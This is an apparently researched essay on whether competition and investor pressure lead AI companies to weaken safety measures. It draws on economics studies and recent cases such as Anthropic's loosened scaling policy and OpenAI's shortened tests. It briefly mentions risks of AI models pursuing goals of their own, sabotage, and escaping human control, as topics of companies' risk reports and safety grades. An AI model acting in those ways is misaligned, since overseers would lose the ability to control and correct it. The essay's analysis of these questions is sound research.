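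The 10% group was added later, and its 97 players chose unsafe development 64% of the time. That difference was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant after adjusting for the players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. About two-thirds of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with under a quarter in the 60% group.

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. They also found signs that players took more risks when they were behind.

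Exploratory results like these can suggest what to test next, but they are weak confirmation. Among twenty unrelated patterns, about one should be statistically significant by chance. The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, could be such a chance result. It was significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and it appeared mainly when both players had last played safe. Players who had just made an unsafe move were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another when they were ahead.

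The copying is much too strong to be luck, but one player's move may not have caused the other's. If both players in a pair like speed, many unsafe moves will follow unsafe moves even if neither player is reacting to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allowed for some pairs being riskier throughout, and there the effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large and just missed significance (p = 0.057).

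The rules of the game also gave players a reason to copy a rival's unsafe moves. Suppose a game in the 90% group lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the rival always plays unsafe. A player who always plays safe is certain to lose, with about 5 points. A player who always plays unsafe ties, and can expect about 7 points even with a 90% chance of losing everything. In the 60% group, the figures are 5 and 27. So players who answered one unsafe move with another were following an incentive built into the game, and we can't learn from the game whether AI companies face the same one.

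The experiment has two limitations that matter more for AI. A player's risk could not hurt the rival or anyone outside the game, so the experiment doesn't show whether people hold back when their mistakes would harm strangers. It also had no group that played alone, so Fernández Domingos and Han could not measure whether competition itself made people take more risks. They cite earlier laboratory contests that come closer to answering that question. Participants in those contests often took bigger risks when only the winner got a reward or when they had little chance of winning, although the effect varied with the rules and the participants.

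Better evidence on racing comes from scientists doing their normal work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies researchers who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Credit goes mainly to the team that publishes a structure first, and teams usually can't see how far their rivals have got. Teams deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which rates each one on objective measures, such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve.

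Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone began work on it, using facts such as the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of estimated importance were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the more important proteins over two months sooner, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to around the 25th percentile.

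Difficulty alone does not seem to explain why work on important proteins was of lower quality. Adjusting for complexity barely changed the result. Hill and Stein also looked at federally funded groups whose job is to map a wide variety of proteins, and who publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. These groups have less reason to race, and among them quality fell less as importance rose. If difficulty were the whole explanation, it should have fallen just as much. In a survey of scientists from several fields, Hill and Stein also randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed they had strong competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

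Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that when teams of these scientists were beaten to publication, they received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. The scientists raced even though the loser kept most of the citations, whereas the two firms in the earlier example stopped racing once the loser kept a little over half of the prize. This is probably because a rushed structure still earns the scientists credit, while a disaster in the two-firm example destroyed the prize.

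Other teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that a typical repeat costs $120,000, and that the total since the archive opened in 1971 is between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion.

### Competing for customers

Businesses that compete for customers can lose out by being careful. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 testing stations in New York State, most of them garages that also repaired cars. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price, but they could compete by being lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year.

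Each additional rival within a fifth of a mile raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each additional rival, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

Garages with more rivals nearby might have had higher pass rates for an innocent reason, such as better repairs, so Bennett and colleagues made several comparisons to check. Some stations tested only vehicles belonging to their own organisation, such as a city or an electricity company. These stations had no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. The researchers also compared older and newer cars. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes stored in a car's computer just before the test, and a looser rule made this easier for models from 2000 or earlier. Competition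 raised pass rates for those cars but had almost no effect on newer ones.

An extra rival raised pass rates about four times as much at new garages as at established ones. Many of the new garages were struggling to survive, and 40% closed within a year. Weak teams also take the biggest gambles in some of the race models. The state tried to stop the cheating. In 2010 it audited every station at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

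Bennett and colleagues point to similar behaviour elsewhere. When a third credit-rating agency entered the market, ratings rose, which benefited the companies that paid for them. Liver-transplant centres facing competition admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily to move them up a waiting list that gave priority to sicker patients.

Hospitals have also responded to competition by taking better care of their patients. In 2006, England's National Health Service let patients choose their hospital, gave them information about the quality and timeliness of care, and began setting prices centrally instead of leaving them to negotiation. According to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, hospitals were paid only if they attracted patients, and because prices were fixed, they had to compete on quality.

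*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) used this reform to measure the effect of competition at 162 hospitals, each discharging about 68,000 patients a year. The reform put more pressure on hospitals with rivals nearby than on those that were the only practical choice for local people. The study compared how results changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes the effects of lasting differences between hospitals and of anything that changed equally everywhere. After the reform, patients in the more competitive areas were less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

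This method works only if the hospitals would have followed the same trend without the reform. Hospitals with many neighbours tend to be in cities, where staffing or patients' health could have improved for other reasons. Gaynor and colleagues call the effect of competition on health care quality contested.

New York's garages and England's hospitals both worked under fixed prices, so they could attract people only by offering them more of what they wanted. Patients wanted to survive and go home sooner, but owners of faulty cars wanted to pass the emissions test, and passing those cars left other people breathing their exhaust.

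Buyers sometimes care about harm to other people, and competition can then benefit the public. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, modelled carmakers whose customers dislike polluting. If the cars are otherwise alike, competition pushes prices down, and a carmaker can avoid competing on price alone by selling a cleaner car. It gains more from doing so when customers care more about pollution and when price competition is stronger.

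Aghion and colleagues tested this on the patents of 7,060 firms in the car sector, comparing 1998–2002 with 2008–2012. They classed inventions for electric and hydrogen vehicles as clean and inventions for combustion engines as dirty. They used surveys in 25 countries to measure how much people were willing to pay to protect the environment. When attitudes in a firm's markets became greener by one standard deviation, its clean patents grew about 16% faster than its dirty ones. If competition was also one standard deviation stronger than average, they grew 20% faster. Competition alone made no clear difference after adjusting for fuel prices, industry, home country and other factors.

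Fuel prices affected clean patenting more than competition or attitudes did over that decade. Environmental concern fell in most of the countries, yet the share of clean patents rose by 35 percentage points. Aghion and colleagues attribute about 20 of those points to a doubling of fuel prices. They estimate that changes in attitudes and competition together reduced the share by about 1 point. Their study measured inventions rather than pollution. Competition makes cars cheaper, so people buy more of them, and total emissions can rise even if each car is cleaner.

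| Setting | What earns the reward | Who bears most of the harm | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein research | Publishing first | Later teams that have to redo the work | Faster work of lower quality |
| Emissions tests | Letting the car pass | People who breathe the exhaust | More faulty cars pass |
| English hospitals | Care that patients choose | The patient | Fewer deaths |
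| Car technology | A cleaner car, if buyers want one | The public | More clean patents where buyers care |

Competition seems to improve safety when buyers can judge quality and want the harmless option. Hospital patients had some information about quality and good reason to want good care. Drivers in New York also knew what they were getting from a lenient garage, but they preferred it. The protein research suggests that visible quality may not be enough, since the archive publishes its ratings and the team that finishes first is still rewarded more. This is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on five studies of very different settings.

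### How closely the settings resemble AI

Protein research is the best match for the race to build the most capable model. In both, a few expert teams work on the same problem, partly in secret, and being first brings prestige. AI labs compete for a much larger commercial prize, which could make them hurry more, and they know more about their rivals' progress than the protein teams do. The main difference is that a second team can replace a poor protein structure for $120,000, while an AI company can often fix a faulty model but could not undo a catastrophe. The study is therefore good evidence that racing makes experts less careful, but much weaker evidence that they would be equally careless if a mistake could ruin them.

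The garages resemble AI companies whose customers want something that puts other people at risk. Most AI customers don't intend to cause harm, just as the drivers didn't intend to pollute. A business may want an agent that works through the night without stopping to ask for permission, and may not think much about whose systems the agent could damage. A company that insists on having its agent ask could lose the customer to one that doesn't. However, the garages cheated on a test with known rules, while much of the care that AI companies take is voluntary, so they may be able to reduce it without breaking any law.

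The hospital study is more relevant to everyday reliability, because a customer let down by an unreliable model can switch to another, much as a patient can choose another hospital. But English hospitals could not win patients by cutting prices, so the study doesn't show how competition affects care when hospitals can. AI companies do compete on price, and a company trying to save money may spend less on testing.

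The car study is encouraging for companies that hope to attract customers by being responsible, but only if enough customers are willing to pay for responsibility and can recognize it. Car buyers can easily tell an electric car from a petrol one, but people choosing an AI model can't see how thoroughly its developer tested for rare disasters.

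## Have AI companies weakened their safety measures because of rivals?

Google kept its best chatbot from the general public for more than a year after announcing LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's leaders told staff that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. In January 2023, the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI products, and had created a "green lane" to speed up ethics reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that April that some employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to release it.

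Google's is the clearest case of an AI company lowering its standards because of a rival's release. The change came within weeks, Google's internal documents described it, and neither the law nor Google's technology had changed much in the meantime. But the standards mainly concerned false and offensive answers, which users can often spot for themselves, and few people feared that a chatbot of that period could cause a catastrophe.

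OpenAI may have hurried for the same reason. In February 2023, the New York Times reported that its executives had pushed to release ChatGPT partly because they worried that other companies would release chatbots first. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research. It began selling Claude in March 2023, after other companies had released similar systems, explaining that the gap between its model and those already available to the public had narrowed.

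### Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each one required. If a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. As late as May 2025, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

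Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI (Williams and Freund, 2026). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union also drew on them. This is good evidence for Amodei's "Race to the Top", because many of these companies copied a cautious practice before any law required it, although adopting a framework is much easier for a company than joining a pause in development.

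The first version of Anthropic's promise had a footnote that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer, including an ordinary competitor, that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the promise was binding, and failed to correct people who believed it.

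The company also loosened other parts of the policy, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records in a list of past changes.

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines had crowded out more thorough testing |
| March 2025 | No more promise to design the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | It added needless complexity |
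| May 2025 | The security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Few employees could do it, and misuse by many users was the larger danger |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause | Rivals might not pause |
| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information had become too sensitive to share widely as the company grew |

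Anthropic blamed rivals for only one of these five changes. The reasons it gave for the others are plausible, but a company short of time could have given the same ones. Before the 2024 change, Anthropic had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it then doubled the time allowed. The May 2025 change took effect shortly before the launch of Claude Opus 4. That was the first model to need the security standard in question, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A launch date puts pressure on a company whether it was chosen to beat a rival, please customers or follow an internal plan, so we can learn little about rivalry from these changes.

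### Why the promise disappeared

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, it said, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

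Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise based on what it expected rivals to do. Firms in many of the race models also act on their expectations. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and any company could claim to have one to justify dropping an inconvenient rule.

Not all of the other explanations depend on rivals. One is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A company with no competitors would also dislike paying for safeguards, although it would lose less by pausing.

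The timing suggests another explanation, that Anthropic may have raised a safety threshold because its models were getting close to it. On 10 February, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main dangers from a model with goals of its own and explaining how it had dealt with them. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

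Anthropic therefore removed a rule when it was close to applying, but continued the work the rule required. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. If Anthropic dropped the rule to avoid that work, it gained very little.

Some of the promised safeguards may also have been out of reach. The old policy would eventually have required security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed how much effort the existing protections had taken and thought the most demanding level of security was not yet possible. A company that waited for security to improve would fall behind its rivals, so the technical difficulty and the competition reinforced each other.

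The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic also faced pressure from Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. On the day the new policy took effect, he gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of its models. Those limits belong to a separate policy on how customers may use Claude, so removing the promise to pause would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, although the timing looks suspicious.

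### How much was lost

Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises other people relied on, which would make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another in future agreements. He credited the company with announcing the change before it broke the rule in practice. In a second post, he advised readers to treat the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

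Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, then became more sympathetic. They saw three options for a company that could not get its safeguards ready in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could invoke the exception and argue that it was adding little to the danger, which would tempt it to understate the risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

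How much was lost depends largely on how likely Anthropic was to pause. If there was no chance of a pause, it gave up only a misleading statement. But even a modest chance was valuable, because a leading lab that stopped work because its own model was too dangerous would have alarmed governments more than any report. Under the new policy, Anthropic could report that the risk is unacceptable and release the model anyway.

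Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, which include separate AI systems that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It also promised a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, covering unreleased models if they pose significant extra risks. One goal was an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards that could match the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this goal, and declared it complete in October 2026, almost three months early, in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

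### Waiting for each other

The new policy has an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a model that could dramatically speed up research, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If one rival has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic about the same, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

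The first rule resembles the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which the leading team takes more precautions when its lead is longer. None of the rules requires a delay when competitors are close and at least one of them is careless. That is probably the most common situation, given how close the leading American labs are. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in other cases, which leaves the decision to the company.

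Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards and let the company weaken them if rivals were careless, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and has the company strengthen them if rivals are careful. The starting point can change the outcome. If two labs start with weak safeguards and each promises to adopt strong ones once it has strong evidence that the other has done so, each waits for the other and neither improves. If both start with strong safeguards and promise to keep them until the other drops its own, they can keep them indefinitely.

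Other companies wrote similar clauses into their frameworks in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised that April, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These promises make the clause harder to abuse, mainly because the public announcement would let critics challenge OpenAI's reasoning.

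Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and said Google's adoption of them might depend on what others did. Meta's framework from the same month included a test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The result of that test also depends on rivals, because a model adds less danger if a competitor has already released something similar.

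Each of these conditions is reasonable by itself. If everyone can already download a dangerous model, one company does little for safety by withholding its own. But when several companies have such conditions, one careless release can allow all of them to relax their safeguards at the same time.

### The threshold arrives

On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's wording changed across three versions of its prospectus. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. In the 10 November version, it based its conclusion that it had met the threshold on its overall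 rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The decision was close. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. The nonprofit METR calculated a factor of 1.97, using figures from a private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

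Anthropic had also changed the definition twice since February. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. A company that wanted to avoid its own rule might make this sort of change. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of AI rapidly improving itself, which had proved difficult to define. Its November announcement that it had crossed the threshold supports that explanation, since a company trying to avoid the rule would probably not have announced this.

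Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to add stronger safeguards or pause, unless it invoked the exception for rivals. Under the new one, it had to pursue ambitious security research, monitor its internal AI development closely, test its models for harmful behaviour and report on its progress. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security against the best-resourced attackers at this point, but it does not promise to do so alone. By the time it declared the threshold met, it had already chosen to delay training its next model. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its rules required, which may also mean that the rules no longer had much effect on its decisions.

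Anthropic may have found it easier to be candid about the threshold once doing so had less serious consequences. If so, Williams and Freund were right that the old policy discouraged candor. The facts also fit a harsher interpretation, that Anthropic removed the consequences and then announced the event that would have triggered them.

Rivalry also affected what outsiders could learn about the decision. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that redacting METR's evidence had made it harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons may be sincere, but because both are reasons to withhold the same information, outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Without competitors, Anthropic would have had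 much less reason to withhold it.

### Shorter tests and late documents

OpenAI's staff and outside testers had several months to evaluate GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests for GPT-4o into one week. The company launched that model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that it chose the date with Google in mind. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to evaluate newer models, and that people familiar with the work blamed pressure to release quickly.

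OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners and had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. That could be true, since an hour-long automated test may be as informative as one that took a person a week. But some dangers only become apparent after long experimentation. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The number of days is therefore an imperfect measure of care, and the reports don't show how many problems the shorter tests missed.

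Companies also published safety documents late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without one, arguing that the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety document the following month. A late document doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, and rivalry is only one possible cause of the delay. Companies may also put off writing up results because the work is tedious and customers aren't waiting for it.

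The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, tries to compare companies more systematically in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts used public documents and questionnaire answers collected by the institute to grade eight companies in areas such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control.

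Companies that publish a lot get better grades, so a careful but secretive lab would do badly. The grades also depend on a small panel's judgement and predate Anthropic's rewrite. Still, they ranged from C+ to D− among American companies that faced much the same competitors and sold in the same market. Competition may lower the standards of all these companies, but it doesn't explain why some have much higher standards than others.

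### Models that companies held back

The restricted releases of 2026 are harder to explain by rivalry, because the companies gave up sales or time in view of their competitors. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Google initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model at the end of that month. In 2023, by contrast, Google responded to a rival's release by rushing out its own.

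None of these decisions kept a company out of the market for long. Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, although it was still delaying the general release of some frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Business Today. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and Google had announced four Gemini 4 models by 18 November. Companies could apparently delay releases by weeks or a few months despite competition, and the gap between the leading American labs is roughly as long.

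The delays may have been short because the companies fixed the problems, or because they could not wait any longer. Outsiders could tell by comparing what each company said it needed to fix with what it had fixed by release, but only if the company published its requirements beforehand. Anthropic did not publish a list that others could use to judge when its misuse detection was good enough.

### Pressure or excuse?

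Rivalry is a good explanation for Google's change of policy in 2023 and a plausible one for OpenAI's shorter tests. It also explains much of Anthropic's reluctance to promise a pause, because pausing would have hurt a company without rivals far less.

Competition does not explain why Anthropic avoided commitments that would not have put it far behind its rivals. Williams and Freund suggested that the company could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of especially capable models. Anthropic did neither, which suggests that it also wanted to keep its options open, as most companies do whether or not they have competitors.

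If rivals really force a company to weaken its safety measures, it should want rules that bind all of them. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to get such rules than its own argument required. By November, Amodei was asking Congress for mandatory testing, limits on AI that improves itself, and regulators with the power to block a release. Anthropic would have to follow those rules too, so the proposal makes it more likely that the company's argument about rivals was sincere in February, but it doesn't show that the argument was correct. Anthropic removed its promise to pause without testing whether other labs would have followed.

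## How do revenue and investors shape which AI gets built?

Even without rivals, a lab would have to pay for computing, and its investors would expect a profit. Either pressure could lead it to build models faster or to build the kinds that sell best.

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence of how much money is involved, because the company had to publish them before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). For the third quarter of 2026 it reported revenue of $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second. An auditor has to check annual figures, but quarterly ones normally get a lighter review.

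OpenAI, which plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares, does not have to publish accounts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that annualised revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of the year, and that the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years. Outsiders can't check either number. The cloud companies that rent computing to the labs have made even larger commitments. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reported that the rating agency Moody's had added up the data-centre leases and contracts that the five largest have signed but don't yet show on their balance sheets.

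| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Audited annual accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | The company's quarterly accounts |
| The same quarter, as the press had it in October | About $16.8 billion | Reports, before publication, of what investors had heard |
| OpenAI's annual rate of revenue, end of 2025 | Over $20 billion | Its chief executive's forecast |
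| Anthropic's committed spending at 30 September 2026 | $895.4 billion | The company's prospectus |
| Data-centre commitments of the five largest cloud companies | $2.8 trillion | Moody's estimate |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, most of it from an accounting effect. Investors had lent the company money through notes that convert into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts this effect at $94.3 billion. The operating result is a better measure of the business. It fell from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third because costs grew faster than revenue.

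### Paying for the next model

Some of the money that AI labs raise goes back to their investors as payment for chips and computing. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its listing in November brought in about $79.4 billion more, and it sold another $26 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All six make chips or sell computing. A supplier that owns part of a lab profits both as a shareholder and as a seller when the lab builds a larger model, so it has little reason to prefer a lab that finds a way to use fewer chips.

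The lab then orders computing years before it knows how much it will need. In October, press estimates of Anthropic's commitments ranged from $417 billion to $807 billion, partly because the company had left the relevant table in its prospectus blank. It filled in the table on 2 November, and the total came to $895.4 billion. This excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Many of the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the computing.

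Next, the lab uses much of the computing for research and training. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on answering customers' requests in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing models. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives only $8.95 billion for all computing, so either Kahn or the Indian Express has probably misread a category. By either account, developing models seems to have cost at least two and a half times as much as serving them. Anthropic also warns investors that it cannot guarantee the success of any particular training run.

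If the run succeeds, the model brings in money until a better one appears, and then the lab needs a new model. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Competitors catch up quickly. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July.

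The 80% figure is easy to misread. Customers usually switch to a lab's newest model because it is better and costs about the same, and many would have kept paying for the old one if the lab had released nothing. Falling behind a competitor does hurt a lab. The analyst Henry Blodget calculates that Anthropic's monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Mowshowitz blames part of the slowdown on a period when customers found Anthropic's models less useful than OpenAI's. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has risen tenfold since early August. But Anthropic mentions seasonal effects, and many companies had begun to limit what their engineers spent on AI, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown was due to the models.

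Even if a delay applied to every lab, each would lose some revenue, because better models attract new customers as well as rivals' customers. The labs' computing bills would still be due on the same dates.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with it than it has committed to spend with its suppliers. In June they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About 80% of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, and many of them can stop at short notice. Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its own commitments. That gives it a reason to keep improving its models even if Google and OpenAI slow down.

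### How much slack the money buys

Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within twelve months, roughly what it would earn in a year at the third quarter's rate. But its cash, the listing proceeds and the $26 billion from suppliers total about $237 billion, enough to cover three years of payments at that level even with no customers. Later payments will probably be larger. Still, it can afford to wait six weeks before training a model, and probably much longer. When it hurries, it is to avoid losses it expects later rather than to pay its bills.

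Amodei made a similar argument on the day of the listing, saying that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in its systems and that the money strengthened its resolve (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Public shareholders can't vote him out, because one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But they can sell, and a low share price makes it harder to raise money and to recruit people who expect to be paid partly in shares. Most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days before selling all their stock, so many employees have a personal interest in the price in the spring of 2027.

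Anthropic's warning to investors that safety measures could make it lose ground is weak evidence that they have, since companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves if investors sue. A more telling figure in the filing is Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules or commercial terms. The company keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, and it told investors that stricter enforcement could affect its growth. Some of the violations may be harmless, such as reselling access. But the amount shows how a safeguard can directly reduce a lab's sales, even if no rival picks up the customer.

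The need for revenue doesn't fully explain fast releases. Anthropic gets almost all its revenue from AI, whereas Google could support itself with advertising for years. If dependence on model sales set the pace, Google should be slower, yet it kept releasing models rapidly in November.

### What a public benefit charter binds a board to do

OpenAI shows how investors can change a company's legal form. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits, at 100 times the investment for the first backers. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole organization. By December 2024 OpenAI was arguing that it needed far more capital than it had imagined and that investors putting in that much wanted ordinary shares. Investors who provided $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure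 within two years. The Japanese firm SoftBank said in 2025 that it would cut a planned investment of up to $40 billion to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year.

OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. It completed the restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, and investors got the shares they wanted, with no cap on profits. Microsoft held about 27% of the shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

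A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

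The law does not tell directors how much weight to give each interest. A court will accept their decision if they were informed, had no personal stake in it, and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person harmed by a careless release cannot sue to enforce the charter.

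Suppose a company's charter commits it to a public purpose, and its safety staff want to hold back for three months a model that would earn $5 billion. If the directors wait and a shareholder sues, they can cite the public purpose in their defense. The charter also protects them if they read the staff's objections, decide that the benefits are greater, and release the model. Directors of ordinary companies already have wide freedom to forgo profit, so the charter probably matters most when someone offers to buy the company and the directors would otherwise have to seek the best price.

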